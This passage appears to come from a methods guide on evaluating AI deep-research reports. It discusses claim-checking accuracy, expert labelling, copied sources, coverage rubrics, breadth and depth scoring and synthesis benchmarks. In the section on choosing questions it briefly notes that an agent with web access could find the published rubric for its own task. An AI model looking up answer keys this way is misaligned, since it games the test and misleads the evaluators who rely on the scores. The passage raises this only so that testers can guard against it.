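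*MiroEval* (2026), from the AI company MiroMind, applied a version of this checker to newer systems. On text-only tasks, the checker rated 83.3% of statements from OpenAI's service as right, compared with 71.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. MiroMind's own best system got 81.1%. Among the other companies' systems, Kimi K2.5 scored highest for synthesis quality, but only 65.4% of its statements were rated right. MiroMind also added a "conflict" label for cases where sources disagree, which it used only in tasks with user-supplied files. In those tasks, the label applied to between 2% and 5% of each system's statements.

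### How well experts check claims

To measure a checker's accuracy, researchers need claims with known answers, and they usually get the answers from experts. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable those experts are.

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, received AI reports on them and chose the three they felt most confident checking. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among those to be judged. They made 120 of these false by altering real sentences, for example by swapping the findings of two studies or changing "one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to "one in every 300". The other 23 were narrow claims that their sources clearly supported. Students had to pass these hidden checks to be paid in full.

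Without AI help, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly (60.8%). This doesn't estimate their accuracy on ordinary reports, because 84% of the hidden claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result mainly shows that the experts accepted between 27% and 47% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the true claims they judged correctly. The sample was also tiny, since 15 reports at three per expert implies only five experts.

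Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which treats the labels as open to challenge:

1. The experts' labels and reasons form the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI checker judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it must submit its evidence.
3. An expert compares the two explanations and changes the label only if the checker's case is stronger.
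4. The changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the checker against that.

The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, 85.3% and finally 90.9% over three rounds, each with a stronger checker. All three rounds together took about half as much expert time as the original labelling, because there was less to dispute each time. But no comparison group looked again without AI, so part of the gain may come from the second look itself.

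The checker can pass its own errors on to the experts. The published percentages for the first round convert to these counts:

| Before the review | Claims | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, checker right | 40 | Expert corrected 32 and left 8 wrong |
| Expert right, checker wrong | 23 | Expert kept 19 and changed 4 to the wrong answer |
| Both right | 64 | All still right |
| Both wrong | 16 | All still wrong |

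The review therefore removed 32 errors and introduced four. The 16 claims that both got wrong are a bigger problem, because the procedure reviews only disagreements. Stronger checkers later exposed some of the remaining errors, and the total fell from 28 after the first round to 13 after the third.

The other 478 claims in the test set have no independent answers, so it is harder to tell how many of their labels are wrong. The labels are the verdicts experts accepted after reading the checkers' arguments. In two of the three rounds the checker was DeepFact-Eval, the team's own system, and any mistake it persuaded an expert to accept would count in its favour. It scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for its best rival. No rival beat it on the hidden claims, so it is probably the best of the systems tested, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

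The comparison shows why a checker should read whole documents. Four older tools that mostly matched claims to search extracts scored between 52.5% and 58.5%, below the score of about 60% that approving every claim would have earned. DeepFact-Eval summarises full documents and then searches each one for details. This cost $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

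Huang and colleagues plan to rely mainly on AI auditors for future updates, with experts rechecking the labels once more than 5% of them have changed. Errors that the models share would then be a greater danger. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine LLM judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A tester who adopts the procedure should therefore also send experts a random sample of the claims on which everyone agrees.

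### Tracing uncited claims to a source

Many uncited claims have a source elsewhere in the report. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 50 expert-level tasks that includes a method for finding these sources. A language model extracts every claim and decides whether it has its own citation, relies on a cited sentence elsewhere in the report, needs no citation, or has no identifiable source.

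In an example from the presentation of *DEER* at ICML, a machine learning conference, a sentence with a citation states that a type of solar cell has exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes the improvement to layering different materials and has no citation, so the program checks it against the previous sentence's source. A third sentence claims that the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. Nothing earlier in the report supplies a source for this claim, so the program records it as unsourced.

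This is more precise than assigning a citation to every uncited sentence before it, as Onweller and colleagues did, because the model looks for a connection in meaning. But in a test on 131 claims, only about 71% of the citations it recovered were correct.

Han and colleagues call one of their measures "claim factuality", but it measures support:

claim factuality = claims supported by their direct or recovered sources ÷ claims with a direct or recovered source

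The hurricane claim is in neither number, so it could be false without lowering this score. It would lower only a separate measure, the share of all claims that have a source. The program also checks claims only against the report's sources, so it would accept an error copied from one of them.

These are the main results from the conference presentation, scored out of 10. Integrity covers support and the quality of the references, and sufficiency covers the amount of evidence. The overall score also includes structure, style and ethics.

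| System | Meets the request | Sound analysis | Integrity | Sufficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 5.54 | 6.21 | 2.11 | 4.16 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary search | 5.50 | 6.05 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary search | 4.57 | 5.14 | 6.92 | 7.62 | 6.41 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4.79 | 5.33 | 6.97 | 6.89 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 4.66 | 5.56 | 5.90 | 7.61 | 6.42 |
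| Qwen3-235B deep research | 4.22 | 4.80 | 6.44 | 7.90 | 6.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 deep research | 4.51 | 5.31 | 5.96 | 5.66 | 5.98 |
| WebThinker | 4.38 | 4.74 | 6.09 | 6.38 | 5.98 |

Search greatly improved the evidence scores, but deep research had no consistent advantage over ordinary search. Claude's deep-research reports scored lower than its ordinary search reports on integrity and sufficiency. Qwen's reports had the highest sufficiency but the second-weakest analysis, which is less surprising given that three of the sufficiency score's four parts are counts. A report gets full marks on those three with 136 supported claims, 91 valid citations and 37 valid references, which long reports can reach more easily.

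The support verdicts are also rough. Han and colleagues tested their chosen settings on 87 claims that people had checked, 82 of which were supported. The program was right on 77%, so it must have rejected at least 15 supported claims. Accepting every claim would have been right 94% of the time. The integrity scores are therefore probably too low, and differences of a few tenths between systems mean little.

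### Judging a source

A checker also needs to know how much weight each source deserves. For the report on 20 mph limits, the questions would be:

| Question | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is it primary or derivative? | The data or document where the claim originated | The council's injury records, not a news story about them |
| Is it current? | Corrections, retractions, later editions and longer follow-up | An evaluation after three years, not the first year's figures |
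| Is it independent? | Its own data or reporting | A study of hospital admissions, not an article based on the council's announcement |

A primary source can be weaker evidence than a secondary one. A press release is a primary source for what the council announced, but it is weak evidence that the limit worked. A systematic review is a secondary source, but it may be more reliable than any of the studies it combines.

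Automatic ratings cover only some of this checking. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 web pages that 12 AI and search systems had returned or cited, and GPT-5's sources scored highest overall. The eight criteria included accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the author's credentials. They also included clear layout, which helps readers but has no bearing on whether a page is right. On a five-point scale, the LLM judge's scores differed from people's by about half a point on most criteria but by 0.91 on freshness, so a person should check how current a source is.

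A quicker method is to look up each website in a list of credibility ratings. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used a list of about 8,000 sites and excluded unrated sites from the score. This method can identify well-known sources of disinformation, but it gives every page on a site the same rating. It also doesn't show whether a person wrote the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by AI search engines on politics, health and the environment appeared to be AI-generated.

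All of these methods rate sources one at a time, so they can't show whether several of them are repeating the same information.

### Five citations to one press release

Suppose a report states that a 20 mph limit in the invented town of Ashcombe cut road injuries by 30%, and cites five pages:

| Cited page | Published | Clue to its origin |
|---|---|---|
| County newspaper | 4 March | Names the council's press office |
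| News agency | 5 March | Quotes the same councillor in the same words |
| Motoring website | 5 March | Credits the news agency |
| Road safety charity | 12 March | Links to the newspaper |
| Consultants' briefing | 2 June | Cites the charity |

All five pages trace back to a press release that the council issued on 4 March. The release said that injuries had fallen from 20 to 14 in the first year. It also gave the wrong starting date for the limit, and all five pages repeat it. A shared mistake like this is strong evidence of copying, because separate investigations would be unlikely to make the same one.

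The report would do well on the usual measures. All five citations support the claim, so citation precision is 100%. *DEER*'s measure of source diversity, which depends on how evenly a report spreads its citations, would also be perfect:

diversity = 10 × [1 − (H − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

Here N is the number of references and H is the sum of their squared shares of the citations. With five references cited once each, H and 1/N are both 0.2, so the score is 10. The measure in *Super Research* (2026) flags reports in which one reference dominates, but it would miss this case too, because each page has only a fifth of the citations.

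If a source is four times as likely to report the 30% fall when the fall is real as when it is not, five independent sources multiply the odds that it is real by 4⁵, or 1,024. Five copies that add no checking of their own multiply the odds by only 4.

Language models can make this mistake when writing or judging a report. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which research agents favoured evidence they met early or repeatedly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models give much less weight to exact repetitions, but rewording makes copies harder to recognise. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), an LLM judge accepted 67% of false news stories backed by reworded copies. Filtering out articles that added no new names or quotations reduced this to between 14% and 41%, depending on the test. However, among ordinary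 articles, the filter caught only 17% of those that shared a source with another article. The paper suggests also checking agency credits, the place and date at the top of a story, the outlet's owner, publication times and shared errors.

Once a checker has traced the copies, the simplest remedy is to group the citations by origin and count each group once. Telling a model to discount shared sources is riskier, because *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) found that such an instruction can also make the model give less weight to evidence that isn't a copy. The Ashcombe report should cite the council's injury records, attribute the 30% to the council and mention that it rests on a single year, with 20 injuries before and 14 after. If a later evaluation found a smaller fall over three years, the report should use that figure instead. A university study of the same records would be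 only partly independent, because it could correct a mistake in the council's analysis but couldn't recover injuries missing from the records.

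## Measuring what a report covers and leaves out

A report on 20 mph limits could pass all the checks described so far and still omit the largest study of their effects. To measure coverage, an evaluator needs a list, drawn up from outside the report, of the points a good answer should contain:

coverage = total weight of the listed points that the report contains ÷ total weight of all listed points

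A coverage score depends as much on the list it is measured against as on the report, so it means little unless the reader knows where the list came from.

### Where the list comes from

Experts, a language model, or both can write the checklist for judging a report. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had people write 101 research requests and 2,593 criteria for judging the answers, which took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. Using a language model is much cheaper. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) spent $1,611 on model calls to produce 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, or about $11 per question. In *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 drafted the checklists and experts corrected them. The whole set of 100 tasks took over 1,500 hours of human work.

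| Standard | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's rubric | Many hours of skilled work per question | Points the expert did not know or think of |
| A model's rubric | A few dollars, plus people's time to check it | Points that language models in general tend to overlook |
| Facts pooled from several systems' answers | Running the systems, then merging and verifying what they wrote | Anything that all of them left out |
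| A published survey's reference list | Very little, because the survey already exists | Later work, and good sources its authors did not choose |
| A structured map of the topic | Building the map and writing a criterion for each link | Whatever is missing from the material behind the map |

Pooling works well when the systems differ. If five systems write about 20 mph limits and only one finds the largest study, the other four lose credit for omitting it, but if none finds it, no system loses credit. A sixth system that finds it later gets no credit until someone rebuilds the pool. Someone also has to remove false claims from the pool, or systems will lose credit for not repeating them.

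Sharma and colleagues describe ReportBench, a benchmark that compares an agent's citations and statements with those in a published survey on the same topic. They object that this favours reproducing the survey over giving a different but equally valid answer. A reference list also shows which works its authors thought relevant, not what a report should conclude from them.

A rubric written by a model may favour related models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria for *DRBench Pro*, and Claude Opus 5 came first in the test. Huang and colleagues therefore had a different model, Kimi K2.6, write new questions and criteria from the same starting points, and compared four agents on 10 of the new questions. Claude Opus 5 still came first, but its score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten questions are too few to measure favouritism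 precisely, but the drop of about 17 points shows that an absolute coverage score means little without the questions and criteria behind it.

### Criteria written by people

For each request in *ResearchRubrics*, one person drafted the wording and the criteria, a second sent them back for revision until they were satisfactory, and a third made the final changes, all without using a language model. *ResearchRubrics* defines these "experts" as people with a strong technical background who are good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they were familiar with but were not necessarily specialists, so their criteria may omit things that only a specialist would know.

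The largest group of criteria, 39%, covers implicit requirements, meaning things a well-informed person would expect without asking for them. For example, someone who asks how a medical treatment works would also want to know its side effects. Another 28% cover what the user explicitly requested, and 16% cover synthesis. The rest cover clarity, instructions such as a required format, and references.

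Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Negative weights are for faults. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction marks a criterion as mandatory, because an answer that fails it is seriously flawed, and smaller weights mark optional ones. An LLM judge decides whether the report satisfies each criterion fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The score is:

score = sum of (weight × degree of fulfilment) ÷ sum of the positive weights

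In the paper's example, the task is to weigh up the effects of social media on society. A report earns 5 points for identifying at least five affected areas of society and 3 for mentioning a relevant law, and it loses 4 for making sweeping statements about mental health without citations. Suppose a report identifies five areas, mentions no law, and makes some unsupported statements, so the judge marks the last criterion as partly met. Its score is (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

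A tester can also refuse partial credit and count "partly" as "not at all". The same report then gets 5 ÷ 8, or 62.5%, because the fault it partly committed no longer counts against it. This makes the scoring stricter on good qualities but more lenient on faults.

Sharma and colleagues found that AI judges agreed more with people when there was no partial credit. The F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was added as a third. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones. But agreement is easier with fewer options. If the verdicts were equally common, guessing would score about 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three, so the judges beat guessing by about the same margin either way.

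These are the results for three deep-research agents in their 2025 versions:

| Agent | With partial credit | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The paper attributes the lost marks mainly to missed implicit context and weak reasoning about the retrieved material. Implicit requirements made up 45% to 49% of the failed criteria in an average task, but they were 39% of all criteria, so the agents failed them only somewhat more often than their number would suggest. Most of the missed implicit criteria were optional. Among the mandatory criteria, the user's explicit requests made up a larger share of the failures.

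In tasks with criteria for synthesis, failures of synthesis made up 25% to 29% of the total. Scores were also lower on tasks with at least four dependent reasoning steps than on the simplest tasks, but only by three to six points. The paper calls this a collapse and attributes it to the basic design of current systems. A small decline in three products, all now old, is weak evidence for that.

The study's advice on wording criteria is more useful. Adding a few examples in brackets raised the judges' agreement with people by one to three points. Having a language model expand each criterion to about 100 words lowered agreement from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. The model had been instructed to add missing information, so the judge was probably marking a more demanding criterion than people had. The result shows that expanding a criterion can change its meaning, but leaves open whether a model can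 write a good one from scratch.

### Breadth and depth

Two reports with the same number of listed points can cover a topic very differently. One may touch on every part of the topic, while the other explains two parts thoroughly and ignores the rest. *DRBench Pro*, published in October 2026, scores breadth and depth separately, using a map of each topic.

The map is a tree of Wikipedia articles. It starts from one article, such as the one on roguelikes (a genre of video games), and follows links for up to three steps. One path runs from the genre to the 1980 game *Rogue*, then to *Hack*, which *Rogue* inspired, and then to the versions of *Hack* for other computers. Each link becomes a criterion, such as whether the report says that *Rogue* inspired *Hack*. A question covers ten branches, each usually with one criterion at the top, five below it, and five below each of those five, for 310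 criteria in all. The agent receives only the question, written in ordinary language.

An LLM judge gives each criterion a value x, which is 1 if the report fully satisfies it and 0 otherwise. At the ends of the tree, breadth and depth both equal x. Everywhere else, they combine x with the scores of the links below:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth of the links below)

depth = 0.25x + 0.75 × c × (weighted average depth of the links below)

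The factor c is 1 if the report covers the link and 0.75 if it doesn't, so skipping a step in a chain reduces the credit for what follows. The weighted average gives the best-covered link twice the weight of the second-best, the second-best twice the weight of the third, and so on. For the whole report, breadth is the plain average of the ten branches, while depth uses the same halving weights.

The overall score is the geometric mean:

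overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.2 would get √0.16, or 0.4. One with 0.5 for both would get 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.5 in each case, so the geometric mean is what penalises the imbalance. The formulas can't actually produce a pair as lopsided as 0.8 and 0.2, but applying them to three invented reports shows how they behave:

| Invented report | Criteria met | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
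|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten main points and nothing below them | 10 of 310 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| The first two levels of all ten branches | 60 of 310 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Five branches in full, the other five ignored | 155 of 310 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The first report satisfies only 3% of the criteria, yet its score would exceed the average scores of four of the 16 agents tested. The third ignores half the topic and still gets almost full marks for depth, because the depth score depends almost entirely on the best few branches. Depth therefore can't reveal omissions, and even the overall score can hide large ones. Someone looking for gaps should read the scores for each branch.

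Huang and colleagues tested the agents in July and August 2026. Nine used their own web search, and seven were language models that could search only a saved copy of Wikipedia. The table shows seven of the 16, with their ranks in brackets:

| Agent | Breadth | Depth | Overall | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1% (1) | 61.9% (1) | 57.0% (1) | 5,273 |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1% (2) | 53.7% (5) | 51.0% (2) | 1,732 |
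| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 45.8% (4) | 54.3% (2) | 49.5% (3) | 5,298 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Wikipedia only | 46.6% (3) | 50.4% (6) | 47.9% (4) | 2,302 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1% (7) | 54.0% (4) | 47.8% (5) | 4,447 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 40.0% (11) | 54.1% (3) | 46.1% (6) | 8,987 |
| GLM 5.2, Wikipedia only | 44.6% (5) | 47.1% (10) | 45.3% (joint 8) | 1,599 |

Claude ranks first on both measures, but Perplexity rises from eleventh for breadth to third for depth, and GLM drops from fifth to tenth. Second to fifth place for depth are within 0.7 points, so their order means little. The changes in rank closely match report length. Seven agents averaged more than 3,000 words, and all of them except Claude rank higher for depth than for breadth. Of the nine that wrote less, eight rank lower for depth and one is unchanged. Most of the shorter reports came from the models limited to Wikipedia,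 so length may not be the only reason.

The standard also favours reports that resemble Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.9% when it could search only Wikipedia and 36.5% with its own web search, although its web reports were longer. The researchers attribute the gap to different ways of exploring a topic. Another likely reason is that the Wikipedia-only setup was searching the articles the criteria came from.

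Many of the criteria are also details that a good report could leave out. Four fifths of the criteria are at the third level. For the question about roguelikes, one criterion requires the report to say that games used preset seed values to generate very large worlds, a detail the researchers themselves call optional. Claude's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean its reports lacked 43% of what a reader needed.

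The structure seems to help in comparing reports. Three people with PhD-level training rated six reports on each of 12 questions, and Huang and colleagues compared their rankings with two kinds of score. The average rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.83 for the overall score and 0.60 for a simple count of satisfied criteria.

Models sometimes find relevant information but leave it out of their reports. In their reports on 24 questions, the models limited to Wikipedia left out 47% of the points that were fully covered in the pages they had retrieved.

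### Choosing the questions

Real requests show what people want from these systems, but they are often vague. Perplexity, an AI search company, built the 100-task benchmark in *DRACO* (2026) from requests to its own research agent. The company sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 whose answers had left users dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and expanded the requests, and a filter kept difficult ones with clear criteria for success.

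The expansion changed the tasks considerably. One request was little more than a list of keywords about industrial automation: market size, robot adoption, government initiatives, contracts and advice for sales representatives. Its expanded version specified Saudi Arabia, the years 2015 to 2025, two companies, four numbered parts and an appendix of links. The added detail makes scoring more consistent, but it removes much of the work of deciding what the user needs, and the agents in *ResearchRubrics* lost many of their marks on that work.

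Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with web search (59.8%), Gemini (59.0%) and OpenAI's o3 agent (52.1%). Perplexity's methods could have biased the result in either direction. The company used requests on which its own product had disappointed users, and had experts revise any task on which its agent scored above 90%. But it also expanded the requests in ways that had correlated with successful answers on its own service.

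The scores also depend on the judge. Perplexity's 70.5% came from Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 gave the same reports 50.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 75.5%. Perplexity came first with all three judges, but the o3 agent scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and lower with the other two.

*LiveResearchBench* began with a survey of what people would ask a research agent. Experts then wrote tasks of those kinds and used clarifying questions from two existing agents to remove ambiguities. The final tasks specify the scope and, where it matters, the audience and format. This detail makes comparisons fairer, but it means that the benchmark, like *DRACO*, tests how an agent responds to an unusually careful user.

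The two benchmarks also handle changing facts differently. Many tasks in *LiveResearchBench* have a slot for the current date, so the agent has to search for recent information rather than rely on its training data. But because the answers keep changing, the checklists can't contain them. For a task about the American market for AI services, one item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. The judge sees only the task, the checklist and the report, so a wrong figure may well pass. About half of the criteria in *DRACO* check specific facts, which makes errors easier to catch, but some of those facts will go out of date.

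Searching the live web also makes results hard to repeat, since two agents tested a month apart may find different pages. A frozen collection gives every agent the same material, which is why Huang and colleagues used a saved copy of Wikipedia for seven of their agents. But tests on a frozen collection don't measure how well an agent finds recent or obscure sources on the open web, so a tester who wants to measure that and also get repeatable results needs both kinds of test.

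The agent may also find the answers online. *DRACO* and *ResearchRubrics* publish their tasks and criteria, so an agent with web access could find the rubric for its own task, and later models may see it in training. Surveys and Wikipedia articles are online too. A tester can keep the criteria private, write new questions regularly, block known copies and search the agent's log for visits to them. A leak does less harm with a checklist like the one in *LiveResearchBench*, which contains no answers and mostly restates the task.

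### Length and mere mention

A longer report has more chances to include something on the list. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports by Gemini and OpenAI scored somewhat higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.20 to 0.28. Some of that advantage is deserved, but a report can also gain points by naming many things without explaining any of them.

The simplest remedy is to write criteria that require a relation or a reason. These examples are for the invented report on 20 mph limits:

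| A mention is enough | A relation or reason is necessary |
|---|---|
| Mentions the largest study | States that the largest study found no benefit, and explains why it deserves more weight than the smaller ones |
| Discusses drivers' speeds | Gives the change in average speed and explains how it could affect injuries |

The criteria in *DRBench Pro* are of the second kind. The sample report on roguelikes discussed early games with simple graphics but got no credit for the criterion about *Hack* because it didn't mention that later versions used graphical tiles.

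Wang and colleagues go further and give no credit to a report that only describes how to find a figure or says that the figure is unavailable. The first rule is sensible, but under the second, a report that correctly says no reliable figure exists fails the item, while one that invents a number may pass. A better criterion would accept either a sourced figure or an explanation of why there isn't one.

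Penalties can discourage padding and guesswork. In *DRACO*, 415 of the 3,934 criteria have negative weights. Outside medicine, most of these deduct between 10 and 25 points, compared with at most 20 points for satisfying a positive criterion. Dangerous medical advice can lose a report up to 500 points, which could reduce its score to zero whatever else it contained. However, a rubric can penalise only the mistakes its author anticipated, so it can't replace the checks on individual claims.

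Limiting length removes some of the advantage of longer reports. Huang and colleagues had their seven Wikipedia-only models answer 24 questions again with a target of 1,200 words. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 17 points to 11. Qwen3.8 Max fell from 49.1% to 43.3% and lost first place to GLM 5.2, which scored 44.3% but exceeded the target by about 300 words. Length didn't explain every change in score, since Qwen3.7 Plus's score fell even though its reports got longer.

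A length limit also changes the task, because the agent has to decide what to leave out. That is a fair test if the reader wants a short briefing, but it may penalise a thorough literature review. When the task has no natural limit, a tester can publish the average length next to each coverage score and repeat the comparison on reports of similar length.

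## Judging synthesis and novelty

A report can cover every important study and still fail at synthesis if it leaves readers to work out what the studies show together. To judge synthesis, an evaluator has to check each source and follow the report's reasoning from one source to another.

### A list and a synthesis

Suppose three invented studies of 20 mph limits disagree. One report deals with them like this:

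> Study A found that injuries fell by 30% after a town lowered its limit. Study B found no effect in 40 towns. Study C found a fall of 15% in six towns. Overall, the evidence shows that 20 mph limits make roads safer.

Another report deals with them like this:

> The studies disagree, probably because they used different methods and the towns took different measures. Study A counted 20 injuries in one town before the change and 14 after it, with no comparison town, so the fall could be due to chance. Studies B and C both used comparison towns. The 40 towns in Study B only put up signs, and their injuries fell no faster than in the comparison towns. The six towns in Study C also built speed humps, and their injuries fell by 15% relative to the comparison towns. Signs alone therefore seem to achieve little. Limits combined with humps may reduce injuries, but Study C can't separate the effect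 of the limits from that of the humps.

Both passages could describe all three studies accurately and cite them correctly. The difference lies in what they do with the disagreement, which an evaluator can examine with four questions:

| Question | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the conflict? | No, it only puts the results side by side | Yes, and it suggests a reason |
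| Does it weigh the evidence? | No, each study counts as one vote | Yes, it gives Study A little weight and explains why |
| Does the conclusion follow? | No, the largest study contradicts it | Yes, each part rests on a study with comparison towns |
| Is its confidence proportionate? | No, "shows" is too strong | Yes, it also states what remains unknown |

A quick test is to imagine that one study had found the opposite. If Study B had found a large fall in injuries, the first report could have kept its conclusion word for word, so Study B evidently played no part in it. The second report would have had to change its conclusion about signs.

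A report that attaches "may" to every claim hasn't distinguished strong evidence from weak. A plausible explanation may still be invented, so the evaluator has to open Study B and confirm that its towns only put up signs.

An LLM judge can help with the first question, but only if it has the sources, because an answer that blends conflicting sources no longer shows the conflict. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this check, in which the judge first decides whether the retrieved documents conflict on the central claim, for example in their figures, dates or definitions. It then decides whether the answer acknowledges the conflict or blends the sources into one unqualified conclusion. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) makes the judge's work easier by recording in advance whether each part of an answer has sources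 that agree, sources that disagree or only one source.

Judging whether a conclusion follows is harder to automate. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which draws its criteria from expert reports, excludes argument validity from its combined score because its general rules for judging arguments need more validation. The best judge in REFLECT marked down fewer than half of the planted reasoning failures.

### What benchmarks count as synthesis

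In *DeepScholar-Bench*, Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems the real synthesis task of writing a scientific paper's related-work section, which explains how earlier research bears on the paper. They chose 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025. Each system received a paper's abstract and could search arXiv, but not for anything newer than the paper.

Two of the benchmark's seven measures come under "knowledge synthesis". For organisation, an LLM judge compared the system's section with the one the paper's authors wrote. For coverage, a language model split the authors' section into facts, and the score was the share of the essential facts that the system's section contained.

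OpenAI's deep-research agent had a win rate of 85.7% for organisation, including ties, but its sections contained only 39.2% of the essential facts. Search agents built on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro won between 70% and 85% of their comparisons, and their sections contained 28% to 35% of the facts. The organisation scores are less certain than they look because the judge may have been checked against people on as few as seven pairs. It agreed with them in 71.43% of comparisons, and all the percentages in that check are multiples of one seventh.

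To find out how much of the shortfall came from poor searching, Patel and colleagues gave their system the important references from the authors' sections. With Claude writing the text, coverage rose from 30.7% to 52.8%. Better sources closed about a third of the gap, but the system still left out nearly half of the facts, though some omissions are probably harmless.

Neither measure tests how a section handles disagreement. A section that placed three conflicting results under a tidy heading could score well on both. The benchmark's best overall score, 31%, is even less informative about synthesis because it also depends on things like how often other papers have cited the sources.

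*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests conclusions more directly. Its 132 tasks are based on reports that experts published in journals, at conferences and through institutions. A language model extracted criteria from each report, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The 9,430 criteria fall into three groups: information recall, analysis and presentation. An analysis criterion requires a particular conclusion. For instance, a report must attribute the loss of workers from small cities to a mismatch in the kinds of jobs available, and it gets no credit if it gives only some other reason.

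These are the results for five of the eight systems, as they stood in November 2025:

| System | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 40.0% | 49.9% | 89.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 39.1% | 48.9% | 91.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 34.9% | 51.9% | 90.2% | 42.0% |
| Grok Deep Search | 33.5% | 42.5% | 91.4% | 39.2% |
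| Tongyi Deep Research | 23.0% | 35.9% | 86.1% | 29.9% |

Grok came second of the eight for presentation but second from last for analysis, so good presentation did not guarantee good reasoning. This difference barely shows in the total score, which mostly reflects recall. The published averages are consistent with weights of about three quarters for recall, a sixth for analysis and less than a tenth for presentation. Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II*, a leaderboard for a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, gives a later top score of 56.1%. That improvement could have come almost entirely from finding more facts.

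Like other standards taken from a single published report, the analysis score penalises a different but well-argued conclusion. It also does not measure how well a conclusion is argued, so if a criterion required the conclusion that signs alone achieve little, a report could pass by merely asserting it. Li and colleagues found that their LLM judge agreed with people on 91.75% of verdicts, but this figure comes from only ten reports and combines all three groups of criteria. Agreement on analysis may be lower, because judging whether a conclusion matches is harder than judging whether a table is present.

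An alternative is to look for failures of synthesis instead of expected conclusions. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, had GPT-5 examine the work of two agent frameworks on 100 research tasks each. They describe consistency across sources as one of three things a good report needs, along with factual grounding and completeness. They publish counts of errors, however, and not a consistency score. The third row of this table comes from adding up their combinations of errors:

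| Reports with this error (of 100) | Open Deep Research, using GPT-5 | Step Deep Research, using Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected a contradiction or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| Filled gaps with content the sources did not support | 25 | 80 |
| Either or both of these | 26 | 85 |
| Drifted away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these errors | 44 | 13 |

The first two kinds of error involve synthesis in the broad sense of combining sources into a report. They make up 41% of the errors recorded for the first framework and 94% of those for the second. But unsupported content is mostly a matter for the support check. Only the first row is about weighing sources against each other, and that row combines two faults.

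The 10 and 23 are also not failure rates for handling conflicts, because nobody counted how many tasks involved conflicting sources. If only 20 did, neglecting the conflict in 10 would be a 50% failure rate. The difference between the frameworks is also hard to interpret, because they used different models and GPT-5 judged reports it had written itself for one of the frameworks. Yu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5's verdicts matched people's.

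Such an error occurred in one of their cases, where the task was to find evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on its region. For Rapid City Regional Airport, a search result gave direct spending of $295 million in 2023, but the report gave $153 million and didn't mention the other figure. The report also quoted two ratios, 0.0114 and 0.005 jobs per departing seat, and then estimated 1,560 jobs for 500,000 seats. The ratios would give 5,700 and 2,500. An evaluator could find the wrong job estimate with a calculator, but would need the agent's search log or a new search to find the omitted spending figure.

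### Three meanings of "new"

In the second passage on 20 mph limits, the suggestion that speed humps explain the difference between Studies B and C doesn't appear in either study. Whether this makes the report novel depends on what the word means:

| Meaning | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
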